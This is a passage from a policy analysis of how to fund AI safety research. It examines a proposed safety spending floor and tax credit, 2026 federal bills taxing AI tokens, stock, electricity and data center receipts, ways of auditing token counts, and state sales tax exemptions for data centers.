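The last two are especially easy to satisfy. Privacy law already requires companies to do some of the work on data privacy, and "effective human-AI interaction" could describe the design of almost any chatbot. Cybersecurity research would qualify, but the salaries of ordinary security guards and network administrators presumably would not.

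In addition to minimum spending, ARI would require developers to publish their findings, with redactions where publication would be dangerous, and to maintain a public policy on how they assess and manage risks. Publication lets competitors and universities use the results, which is a large part of the case for subsidizing research. It also helps auditors check spending claims. An auditor could question a company that claims $200 million of research but publishes only three thin papers, though good research can fail and leave little to publish.

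To qualify for the credit, a developer must spend more on safety than it did the year before. The outline doesn't specify whether the credit then applies to all of its safety spending or only to the increase. If spending rises from $200 million to $220 million, the credit is $55 million on the first reading and $5 million on the second. On the first reading, the first dollar above $200 million earns a credit of about $50 million. The second reading costs the public far less and rewards only the growth in spending.

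On either reading, a developer cannot claim the credit if its spending stays flat or falls. The rule also limits relabeling. If the developer relabels $60 million of product work in the first year, its reported spending rises from $200 million to $260 million, but it then has to exceed $260 million the next year. To keep benefiting, it would have to relabel more work every year. The Treasury could prevent even the first increase by requiring companies to recalculate the previous year's spending under the same definitions, as the existing research credit does.

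The rule also ignores the share of research spending that goes to safety. A developer that raises its safety spending from $200 million to $220 million qualifies even if its total research budget triples from $10 billion to $30 billion, which cuts the safety share from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. The rule also favors erratic spending over steady spending. A developer that alternates between $200 million and $300 million earns a credit every second year, while one that spends $250 million every year earns nothing, despite the same average. This is a defect because researchers can't do much with a budget that rises by half one year and falls by a third the next. Comparing each year with an average of several earlier years would reduce the problem.

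A credit also has little immediate value to a company that owes no tax. As Ramzanali pointed out, that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and ARI's outline doesn't provide for paying the credit in cash. Profitable companies like Google and Microsoft are best placed to use it.

Even for them, a credit mostly encourages projects that nearly pay for themselves. A $100 million project that brings the company $80 million in benefits loses money on its own but becomes worthwhile if the credit cuts its cost to $75 million. A project of the same cost that brings the company $50 million still loses money, however much it would help everyone else. A floor can force a developer to fund such a project, although the developer would choose its most profitable qualifying projects first. Lawmakers could combine the floor and the credit by giving the credit only for spending above the legal minimum, so that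 taxpayers don't refund a quarter of what the law already requires.

### Which developers a floor would apply to

Becker could borrow his definition of a major developer from an existing law. SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), and puts its heavier duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MultiState (2025), these large developers must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at $100 million in spending on training compute, but the final version follows California's revenue test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes both laws, along with SB 315 in Illinois, as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

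Anthropic's 2026 framework would also cover a developer of very large models with little revenue, provided it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer with a $3 billion research budget and no products yet would be exempt from SB 53's heavier duties but covered by the framework. A 2 percent floor would require that developer to spend $60 million a year on safety research if the floor used the framework's thresholds, but nothing if it used SB 53's. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has other measures of size, including $1 billion in capital raised for AI and 500 employees working on it.

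These thresholds come from disclosure laws, which require developers that cross them to write documents and file reports. Crossing a threshold would cost far more under a spending floor. The developer with the $3 billion budget would have a good reason to hold its revenue at $499 million if earning another million meant spending $60 million on research it didn't want to do. Since the floor is based on the research budget, it makes more sense to base the threshold on that budget too. Applying the percentage only to spending above the threshold would remove the sudden jump in cost.

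A threshold set in training operations becomes less expensive to reach as chips improve. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If later chips do three times as much work for the same price, the cost falls to about $46 million, and smaller companies can reach the threshold.

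Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. The next table is based on the assumption that the largest training run starts at exactly 10^26 operations and triples every year, and on Bengio and colleagues' estimate that training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year.

| Years after the law | Largest training run, compared with the line | Operations needed to match the original model, compared with the line |
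|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 100 percent |
| 1 | 3 times | 40 percent |
| 2 | 9 times | 16 percent |
| 3 | 27 times | 6.4 percent |
| 4 | 81 times | 2.6 percent |

After four years, a developer using one-eightieth of the leader's compute would still be over the threshold, while another could build a model as capable as the one lawmakers had worried about and stay far below it. The revenue test spares many of the companies over the threshold, but nothing in the formula covers capable models built below it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

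That gap is a serious problem for safety rules, because a company that trains a dangerous model cheaply still needs to test and secure it. It is a smaller problem for a spending floor, because nearly all of the money would come from the largest developers. If a company's whole research budget is $50 million, a 2 percent floor would add at most $1 million of safety research.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the definition of a covered model and would have adjusted a dollar threshold for inflation every year. Newsom argued in his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 53 nevertheless gives agencies less power. The state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, but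 the legislature has to enact them.

If the agency can adjust the threshold, it could weaken the floor as easily as preserve it, since it could raise the threshold until only two or three companies were covered. A fixed revenue threshold tends to become stricter instead. Inflation erodes the value of a flat payment, but if the law never adjusts the $500 million for inflation, the requirement will slowly extend to smaller companies.

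### Paying for research and getting safety

The main objection to Becker's approach is that it regulates the inputs to safety work rather than the results. A developer could spend the required amount on unimportant questions and still release a dangerous model. Another might find a cheap, effective safeguard and still have to keep spending. Since the company chooses the projects, it will probably favor ones that also help its products, and the requirement gives it no reason to look for results that would delay a release.

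More spending may not produce more research at first. Suppose there are 500 qualified safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and a new law makes developers double what they spend on them. The companies may bid up salaries, so that the same 500 people do the same work for $1 billion a year instead of $500 million. Higher pay should attract more people to the field over time. A floor on compute would avoid some of this problem by letting existing researchers run more experiments. Compute can be the bottleneck, as it apparently was for OpenAI's team.

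Newsom's plan comes closer to regulating results. For example, developers would have to test that they can shut their models down, and an independent evaluator would check. When a regulator can observe the result it wants, a direct requirement like this is better than a spending rule, because how much the developer spent doesn't matter.

Many of the results that matter most are hard to observe. Baker Botts notes that the incidents leading laboratories have disclosed so far caused no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, so a regulator cannot compare developers by their record of catastrophes. It has to rely on tests, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. The most convincing reply to the objection is that a results-based rule needs better tests than now exist, and a spending floor could help pay for the safety research that produces them. This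 supports adding a floor to safety standards, but not replacing the standards with a floor.

In September 2026 state lawmakers Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree to pace development until safety research catches up, with independent verification. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, presents this as an agreement among companies, not a law. A company could not satisfy it just by spending money. But someone would have to decide when the research had caught up, which is harder than adding up a budget, and any company that slowed down would fall behind its competitors if they didn't slow down too.

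The state could also pay for research outside the companies, so that developers would not choose the projects. SB 53 provided for CalCompute, a public computing facility that could give university researchers compute without their having to ask a company for it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state never funded CalCompute, and Newsom's experts now recommend that it do so. The money could come from a levy but not from a spending floor, which leaves developers in control of what they spend.

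## Bills and proposals to tax tokens and compute

Members of Congress proposed several levies on the AI industry in 2026. The main ones would fund jobs, cash payments to the public, help for displaced workers, or projects such as affordable housing, but none of these would reserve money for safety research. They are still useful models for a safety levy because their drafters had to choose a tax base and a threshold and guess how companies would try to avoid paying.

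### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on August 6. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, describes an annual tax on certain companies that develop large foundation models, sell access to them or modify them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that other companies can build products on. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

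Each year a company would pay either 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of what it receives for AI services and for certain transactions with its affiliates, whichever is larger.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise when it goes higher. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none, but not laid-off workers who retire early. The measure doesn't separate layoffs caused by AI from any others, so a banking crisis would also raise the tax on AI companies.

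The automatic increase is a rare defense against erosion, since most taxes rise only when lawmakers vote to raise them. However, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment might well qualify, and companies would have the strongest reason to ask for relief when the rate was highest.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, colleges and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care and housing. The jobs would have to be full time, with at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave and health coverage comparable to that of federal employees. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* lists scientific research among the fields, so a university could perhaps use a grant to hire AI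 safety researchers.

At its starting rates, the tax would pay for far fewer jobs than the millions its sponsors fear losing. If taxable AI revenue were $100 billion a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each, including benefits. A million jobs would cost 25 times as much, so in an employment crisis nearly all the money would have to come from higher rates or a much larger industry.

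The bill's tax could raise a lot of money even if AI destroys few jobs, because the starting rates apply at full employment too and AI sales could still grow very large. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that the tax will raise little if the predictions of job losses are wrong.

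### Paying the greater of two amounts

The bill taxes whichever of two measures is higher. Casar told the *New York Times* that he wanted to stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token" (interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens*, 2026).

A company whose tokens are worth $1 billion and whose AI revenue is $800 million would owe $24 million under the bill, because the token calculation gives $20 million and the revenue calculation gives $24 million, and the larger amount applies. Suppose the company then bundles its AI with office software and attributes most of the price to the software, which cuts its reported AI revenue to $300 million. A tax on revenue alone would fall to $9 million, but the company would still owe $20 million under the bill because its models process the same tokens as before.

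The design therefore works well against bundling but is less useful against the trick Casar mentioned. A company that made each token twice as long would process half as many tokens, each worth twice as much, so a tax of 2 percent of their total value would stay the same. Changing the definition of a token would matter far more under a tax of a fixed number of cents per token.

The weak point is the term "fair market value". Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may use tokens that would cost $60 at the prices the company charges software developers. The company would surely argue that the tokens are worth $20. Taxing the greater of two measures protects the government only as long as a company can't shrink both. If the company bundled its products and also persuaded the tax agency that its $1 billion of tokens was worth only $600 million, it would owe $12 million, half the original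 bill.

Free use raises a similar problem. Casar's office says the tax applies to the tokens companies sell, while PRIA's summary refers to tokens they process. If the company also gave away tokens worth $500 million, its token calculation would come to $20 million if only sold tokens count and $30 million if all processed tokens do. Counting all processed tokens would make it harder for companies to avoid the tax by giving the AI away with something else.

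Exemptions reduce both calculations. If the law exempted research and nonprofit customers, and they accounted for 40 percent of the company's tokens and 40 percent of its revenue, the bill would fall from $24 million to $14.4 million. The double calculation would not prevent this loss, because lawmakers themselves would have exempted those customers from both.

### Open-weight and local models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying or telling the developer. For these open-weight models, H.R. 10044 would tax the company that deploys the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

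That condition would be difficult to apply. One bank might install an open-weight model and lay off 50 clerks, while another installs it, waits for 50 clerks to leave and doesn't replace them. A new bank might use the same model and never hire clerks. The new bank has not reduced its staff, and the second could claim that its clerks left for unrelated reasons. As with safety research, the law would depend on motives that the company itself reports.

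The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a token tax that would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own machines. The exemption would make the tax much easier to administer, because nobody would have to inspect private servers, but customers could avoid the tax by switching to exempt models. Whether they switched would depend on the rate. A business with a $1 million token bill would save $20,000 by avoiding a 2 percent tax, probably less than it would cost to install and maintain its own model. At 50 percent, it would save $500,000. The exemption would therefore weaken a low tax much less than a high one.

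Under either rule, a safety levy would collect little or nothing from the developer of an open-weight model, even though the developer can't withdraw the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Taxes on stock, electricity and data center receipts

Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4825, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the government half the stock of each large AI company. It covers companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Receipts determine only whether a company is covered. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, and more whenever it issued stock later, to keep the government's share at half.

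The threshold is an extreme notch. If a company is worth $4 billion and has AI receipts of $199 million, selling another $2 million of AI services would cost its owners a stake worth about $2 billion. Many companies would stop growing, sell themselves or split up before reaching the threshold.

Sanders handles bundling differently from Casar, by requiring companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses so that the tax applies only to the AI part. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, says the separated businesses could not share staff or financing with non-AI companies or enter joint ventures with them. Separation would prevent a company from hiding AI revenue in the price of office software, but it would also break up products in which AI is one component.

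Every resident would receive payments from the fund, which could distribute 5 percent of its average value each year. Sanders expects it to hold $7 trillion in stock, so 5 percent would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. But the fund could not sell its shares, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects dividends to pay for the distributions. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are still unprofitable, they are unlikely to pay large dividends soon.

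The stock could also affect safety through its voting rights. A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and appoint representatives to each company's board, where they could press for more safety spending. Reason's list of the expertise required of five commissioners includes labor, the AI industry, national security, privacy and fund management, but not AI safety.

Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 would impose a much smaller charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used in data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so the charge would be about $8.8 million. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute might use ten times as much power and pay $88 million, an effective rate of 0.9 percent.

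Salinas projects that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year for uses that could include public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure. That amount implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of American data centers' electricity use in 2023. If the projection rests on that estimate, it is probably low, because companies have built many data centers since. Metered electricity use is much harder to dispute than the value of a token, but the tax would apply to video streaming services as well as AI developers.

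Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wants to tax data centers' revenue instead. He published a white paper in August, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced his draft legislation on October 23. The draft would tax gross receipts from data center services and deny data centers several existing tax breaks, including faster depreciation. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the rate is "to be determined" and would be higher for data centers that the largest cloud companies use. Wyden wants to prioritize people harmed by AI's economic effects when spending the money.

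A tax on receipts needs a rule for internal use, because a company that runs its own data center doesn't bill itself for compute. Without such a rule, a developer that rents compute would pay the tax through its rent, while a competitor that owns its data centers would not.

The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* objects that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100 percent of a data center's profit in some places. This is plausible because a tax on receipts is owed regardless of profit. If a data center keeps $5 of every $100 it receives, a 3 percent tax takes $3 of that $5 before any other tax is paid. Senator Ruben Gallego's white paper proposes a rate of 10 percent, which would eliminate a 10 percent margin unless the data center could raise its prices.

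Other proposals are narrower or less complete. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax tied to data centers' energy use, which she summarizes as "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would charge data centers the amount they receive in state and local incentives, so those that receive none would owe nothing. Senator Mark Kelly proposes an AI Horizon Fund paid for by the industry, but the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low and uniform taxes, notes that he hasn't specified the tax.

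Some executives also support a tax. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested taking 3 percent of the revenue from model usage, the same as H.R. 10044's starting rate on AI revenue. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10 percent tax on its token usage.

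| Proposal | Base and rate | Who or what is exempt | Use of the money | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 (Casar) | Greater of 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Some research and nonprofit uses, and many uses of open-weight models | Public job creation | In House committees |
| S. 4825 (Sanders) | Half of the company, paid in stock | Companies with AI receipts up to $200 million | Payments to residents | In the Senate Finance Committee |
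| H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centers up to 1 megawatt | Could include public lands, housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure | Introduced, not law |
| Wyden's draft | Data center receipts, rate undecided | Not settled | Priority for people AI displaces | Discussion draft |

### Prospects after the 2026 election

The three numbered bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be more favorable to the bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Wyden will chair the Senate committee that writes tax law.

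Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. They could pass a tax with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but President Trump could still veto it. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) argues that Congress is more likely to remove existing tax breaks for data centers than to enact Wyden's new tax, partly because some Republicans already support removing them. Akin is a law firm that advises companies on such bills, so it has some interest in making them seem close to passing. Still, its point about Republican support is sound, and it suggests that broadening an existing tax may be easier than creating a new one.

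### Fixed charges and falling prices

A token tax can be a percentage of the price or a fixed charge per token. The difference is small at first but grows quickly as prices fall. The table compares a fixed charge of 50 cents per million tokens with a 2 percent tax.

| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Amount owed at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 percent | 20 cents |
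| $1 | 50 percent | 2 cents |
| 10 cents | 500 percent | 0.2 cents |

Lower prices also lead customers to buy more. If they buy 1 trillion tokens at $10 per million, they spend $10 million, and the government collects $500,000 from the fixed charge or $200,000 from the percentage. If the price falls to $1 and they buy ten times as many tokens, they still spend $10 million. The percentage still raises $200,000, but the fixed charge would raise $5 million, assuming the charge itself didn't lead customers to buy fewer tokens.

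The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, makes this objection to fixed charges and says that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years, which would cut a $10 price to a fortieth of a cent. The figure more plausibly describes the cost of matching a given level of performance than the price of the newest models, which customers tend to switch to as they are released. But even a tenfold fall in prices would make a modest fixed charge very heavy.

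A fixed charge would also raise the price of cheap models by a larger proportion. At 50 cents per million tokens, a small model that costs 10 cents would become six times as expensive, while a model that costs $25 would rise in price by 2 percent. A safety levy should instead fall more heavily on the most capable models, which usually cost more and pose more risk.

Salinas's electricity charge would instead become lighter over time. As chips do more calculations per kilowatt-hour, each cent covers more computing, and inflation reduces the value of the cent. A percentage avoids both problems, although it would not charge the same amount for the same quantity of AI. It is the better choice for a levy that funds safety research, because its revenue grows with the industry's sales.

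### Checking the count

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, asking how anyone would "actually identify one token." One practical answer, from Casar's op-ed in The American Prospect, is that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers.

Casar is right that the records exist, but each company decides how to split text into tokens. Two developers can split the same page into 500 tokens and 650 tokens, so a fixed charge per token would tax the second developer 30 percent more for the same work. Many models also produce long reasoning that the user never sees, and legislators would have to decide whether those tokens count.

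*Token Taxes*, a 2026 paper on using such taxes to offset AI's economic effects, proposes auditing in three stages:

1. In black-box verification, auditors check the reported tokens without access to the company's systems. They could, for example, send the model their own requests and compare the number of tokens it appears to use with the number on the bill.
2. Norm-based rates tie the tax to what is normal for similar companies, which makes it less dependent on the company's own count. If a developer's chips could process 1,000 trillion tokens a year and similar companies used 60 percent of their capacity, the government might assume 600 trillion even if the developer reported 300 trillion.
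3. In white-box audits, inspectors examine the company's internal records. A developer whose chips really were idle would have a reason to agree to this, because it could then prove that the assumed figure was too high.

The order keeps costs down, since the most intrusive audits come last. The middle stage is the easiest to get wrong, because developers use their chips for training and experiments as well as for customers, so capacity is only a rough guide to taxable tokens. A company that used half its compute for safety experiments could appear to be evading the tax until someone checked its logs.

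Invoices would provide another check on the number of tokens a developer reports. A developer has an incentive to report few tokens to the government but to bill its customers for many. If business customers had to report their purchases, the tax agency could compare their total with the developer's, as governments do with sales records under a value-added tax. This would not help with free users or a company's own use of its models, because nobody receives an invoice.

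### Taxing final use or business inputs

In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that a token tax on consumers can work like a sales tax, but that sales between businesses should be exempt. Otherwise the tax can apply several times to the same product.

For instance, a data center might charge a developer $50 for compute, the developer might charge a software company $100 for tokens, and the software company might charge a law firm $150 for an AI research tool. A 3 percent tax on every sale would total $9, or 6 percent of the final price. If one company owned the data center, the model and the tool, it would pay only $4.50. The tax would reward companies for merging even if the merger had no other benefit. H.R. 10044 might cause some of this repeated taxation by taxing both developers and companies that resell access to their models, and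 Wyden's tax could add another charge at an earlier stage.

Korinek and Lockwood's solution, however, would defeat the purpose of Casar's bill. Casar wants to tax businesses such as a bank that uses a model to replace its clerks, but their solution would exempt the bank as a business buying an input, while taxing a student who uses the same model at home. When the *Times* asked him about the economists' general objection, he replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

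Albrecht and ITIF also oppose taxing what businesses use to produce things. The burden on smaller firms, which worries ITIF, seems minor at the proposed rates. A small firm that spends $50,000 a year on AI would pay $1,500 more if the provider passed on a 3 percent tax in full. ITIF's objection would be much stronger against a fixed charge that had grown to half the price.

The case against taxing inputs also weakens when an input harms other people, which is why economists who dislike input taxes often support a tax on coal. If the compute used to train a very capable model creates risks that the developer does not bear, taxing it could make the economy more efficient. But a token costs the same whether it is used to summarize a meeting or plan a cyberattack, so a levy meant to put a price on catastrophic risk should probably target the training and use of the most capable models rather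 than tokens in general.

### Foreign providers

Critics also worry that customers would switch to foreign AI. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, said that a token tax would make foreign models more attractive, and The AI Daily Brief calls a tax on providers a subsidy for foreign ones. This is true of a tax that applies only to companies in the United States, but less so of a tax on sales to American customers, which *Token Taxes* favors. Foreign providers would then owe the same tax as American ones, and American companies would owe nothing on their exports.

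Collecting the tax from foreign companies is harder. A large one that wants American customers would probably register and pay, but a small one with no American office might not. Congress could require American businesses to report and pay the tax on their purchases from such companies. Few businesses would go to much trouble to save 2 or 3 percent, so the size of this problem, too, depends mostly on the rate.

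Taxes on data centers are easier to escape. The Tax Foundation argues that Wyden's plan could push investment overseas because it does not cover foreign data centers. Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't need to happen near customers. A safety levy on American data centers could therefore lose revenue and move the training of advanced models to places with weaker oversight. Electricity supply, construction times and export controls on chips limit how much can move, and a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour is unlikely to change many plans.

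### Raising money or slowing AI down

Casar wants his tax both to slow job losses and to fund new jobs. These aims conflict at high rates, because companies that avoid AI because of the tax pay nothing. The conflict hardly arises at the starting rates in H.R. 10044, since the tax would do little to slow job losses.

Suppose a company is choosing between a worker who costs $80,000 a year and an AI system that costs $20,000. A 3 percent tax adds $600 to the price of the system, so the company still saves $59,400 by choosing it. A 300 percent tax would make the two cost the same. At that rate the tax would protect the job but raise no revenue from this company. A 3 percent tax could change the decision only where the worker and the system already cost nearly the same.

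The effect on the industry would also be small. If a 3 percent tax reduced token use by 3 percent while use was doubling every year, use would return to its earlier level in about two weeks. The tax would raise almost as much revenue as if nobody had changed their behavior.

The economists Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon warn, in a Brookings article that Leddy summarizes, that an AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough money to fix the national debt. The effect on adoption is a minor concern at a 3 percent rate, and a jobs program or research fund can be useful without closing the deficit. But they are right that lawmakers should decide what they want from a tax before they design it. They would prefer a broad reform of how the government taxes capital, which would raise money from AI's gains without singling out the technology.

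The tax rate in H.R. 10044 rises with unemployment, so the tax would do more to slow AI as more people lost work. But if it did slow AI, the jobs program would lose some of its income just when more people needed it. A safety levy could avoid this problem if its rate stayed low and direct limits were used to slow AI instead.

### Compute prices and safety

Even if nobody spent the proceeds on safety, a levy might make AI safer by making compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, examines this possibility with a mathematical model in which several developers compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. The researchers calculate the outcome in which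 no developer can do better by changing only its own spending.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute improves safety if and only if performance scales faster than safety, meaning that the same percentage increase in compute raises performance more than it raises safety. If safety scales faster, higher prices make a disaster more likely.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a price increase leads every developer to halve its compute for both performance and safety work, and a more capable system needs proportionally more safety work. If performance is proportional to compute and safety work to its square root, performance falls to 50 percent of its earlier level and safety work to 71 percent, which leaves 41 percent more safety work per unit of performance. If these relationships are swapped, performance falls to 71 percent and safety work to 50 percent, which leaves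 29 percent less safety work per unit of performance. No developer falls behind the others in either case, because they all cut back equally.

It is unclear which case is closer to reality. Much safety research depends on a small number of skilled people, so extra compute may add little. If so, a higher compute price would help. But OpenAI's plan for an automated safety researcher would have turned compute almost directly into safety work, and the team behind it complained of having too little compute. If more safety research comes to rely on compute in this way, a general compute tax could do harm.

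The effect would be small either way at the rates in these bills. A 3 percent cut in compute would raise safety work per unit of performance by only about 1.5 percent in the favorable version of the example, and lower it by about as much in the unfavorable version. A low levy whose proceeds go to jobs or cash payments is therefore unlikely to improve safety much through its effect on prices.

Spending the proceeds on safety would matter much more than the levy's effect on computing. A developer with $10 billion in compute costs would pay $200 million under a 2 percent levy, which would reduce its computing by perhaps 2 percent. If it already spent $200 million a year on safety, giving the proceeds to outside researchers could double total safety spending. The gain would be smaller if the developer cut its own safety budget because others were doing the work, or if the researchers could not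 get access to its models.

The fund would also have to be careful about giving compute to developers. In the model by Jensen and his coauthors, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. But subsidizing a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its competitors often makes a disaster more likely, because the developer can spend the subsidy on performance as well as safety, and its competitors may respond by taking more risks. Grants restricted to safety research are therefore a better use of the money than subsidized compute for whichever company seems the most careful.

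## State tax exemptions for data centers

Most American states already have a tax that would apply to servers and AI chips. Sellers charge the final user of goods a sales tax, and a matching "use tax" covers goods brought in from another state. A data center is the final user of its servers because it sells computing rather than machines. Texas charges 6.25 percent, so an operator buying $1 billion of equipment there would normally owe the state $62.5 million, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. Virginia's combined state and local rate is 5.3 percent, and higher in some regions.

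Thirty-eight states have some form of sales tax break for data centers, so large operators usually owe none of the tax. The revenue would go mostly to ordinary state and local budgets, and none of it is set aside for AI safety. Still, this tax is the closest American example of how a large exemption would affect a levy on compute.

### Who qualifies, and for how long

To qualify for Virginia's tax exemption, an operator must invest at least $150 million, create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage, and sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency. Texas requires 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 well-paid jobs for an exemption of up to 15 years on the operator's purchases. A project with $500 million of investment and 40 jobs gets 20 years. These job minimums are low for projects of this size, since the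 smaller Texas project needs only one job per $10 million invested.

The exemptions also cover replacement equipment. Operators typically replace their servers about every five years, so one that starts with $1 billion of equipment in Texas may spend $3 billion over 15 years and save $187.5 million. It has to meet the investment minimum only once.

Enforcement varies by state. Washington State requires operators that miss their job targets to repay all the exempted tax, according to a summary by the state legislature. Texas auditors have reviewed 20 of the state's 138 certified data centers and found that six did not meet the law's requirements.

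### Forecasts and actual costs

Several states badly underestimated what their exemptions would cost. Ohio offers the fairest comparison because its forecast and actual cost are for the same year. Levy's *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (2026) and CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* both give the state's own figures. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* assigns Ohio's $136 million forecast to 2026, but that forecast was for fiscal 2025, and the one for 2026 was $142 million. Georgia's figures, which also come from TechRadar, are less certain than the others.

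The original forecast for Virginia's exemption comes from a state senator's statement in Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. The exemption's actual cost comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which adds up figures reported by operators without independently checking them. The Washington figures are from ProPublica.

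| State | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Virginia | Up to $1.54 million a year, made in 2008 | $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, including local taxes |
| Georgia | Just under $500 million for 2025 | Almost $2 billion |
| Texas | $14.6 million for the 2014–15 budget cycle | $3.3 billion projected for the 2028–29 cycle |
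| Washington | $53.3 million a year for 2015 to 2019 | More than $117 million in 2023 |

The Texas comparison exaggerates the error, because lawmakers expanded the exemption in 2015 and the later figure is itself a forecast. The exemption now costs more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). Virginia's 2008 forecast was hardly meant to describe 2025. Ohio's error is harder to excuse, because its tax department made the forecast in 2024 by extrapolating from earlier years, just as spending on AI was taking off.

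An exemption costs the state the tax rate multiplied by the exempt firms' purchases, and none of these states limited how much firms could buy tax-free. In Virginia, exempt purchases rose from $21.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025, and the lost revenue rose from $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion, without any vote to make the exemption more generous.

Virginia's data center operators reported $906 million of taxable equipment in 2024 and $821 million in 2025. If they paid 6 percent tax on it, their effective rate on all equipment, including exempt equipment, eroded from about 0.24 percent to 0.14 percent, while the stated rate stayed the same.

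Ohio's contracts show that a state may know little about what an exemption will cost when it signs. Signal Ohio reports that the state had committed $2.3 billion in exemptions, some of it over 40 years, with a warning that the total could be "significantly higher." In 2025 alone, the exemption cost Ohio about 70 percent of the $2.3 billion.

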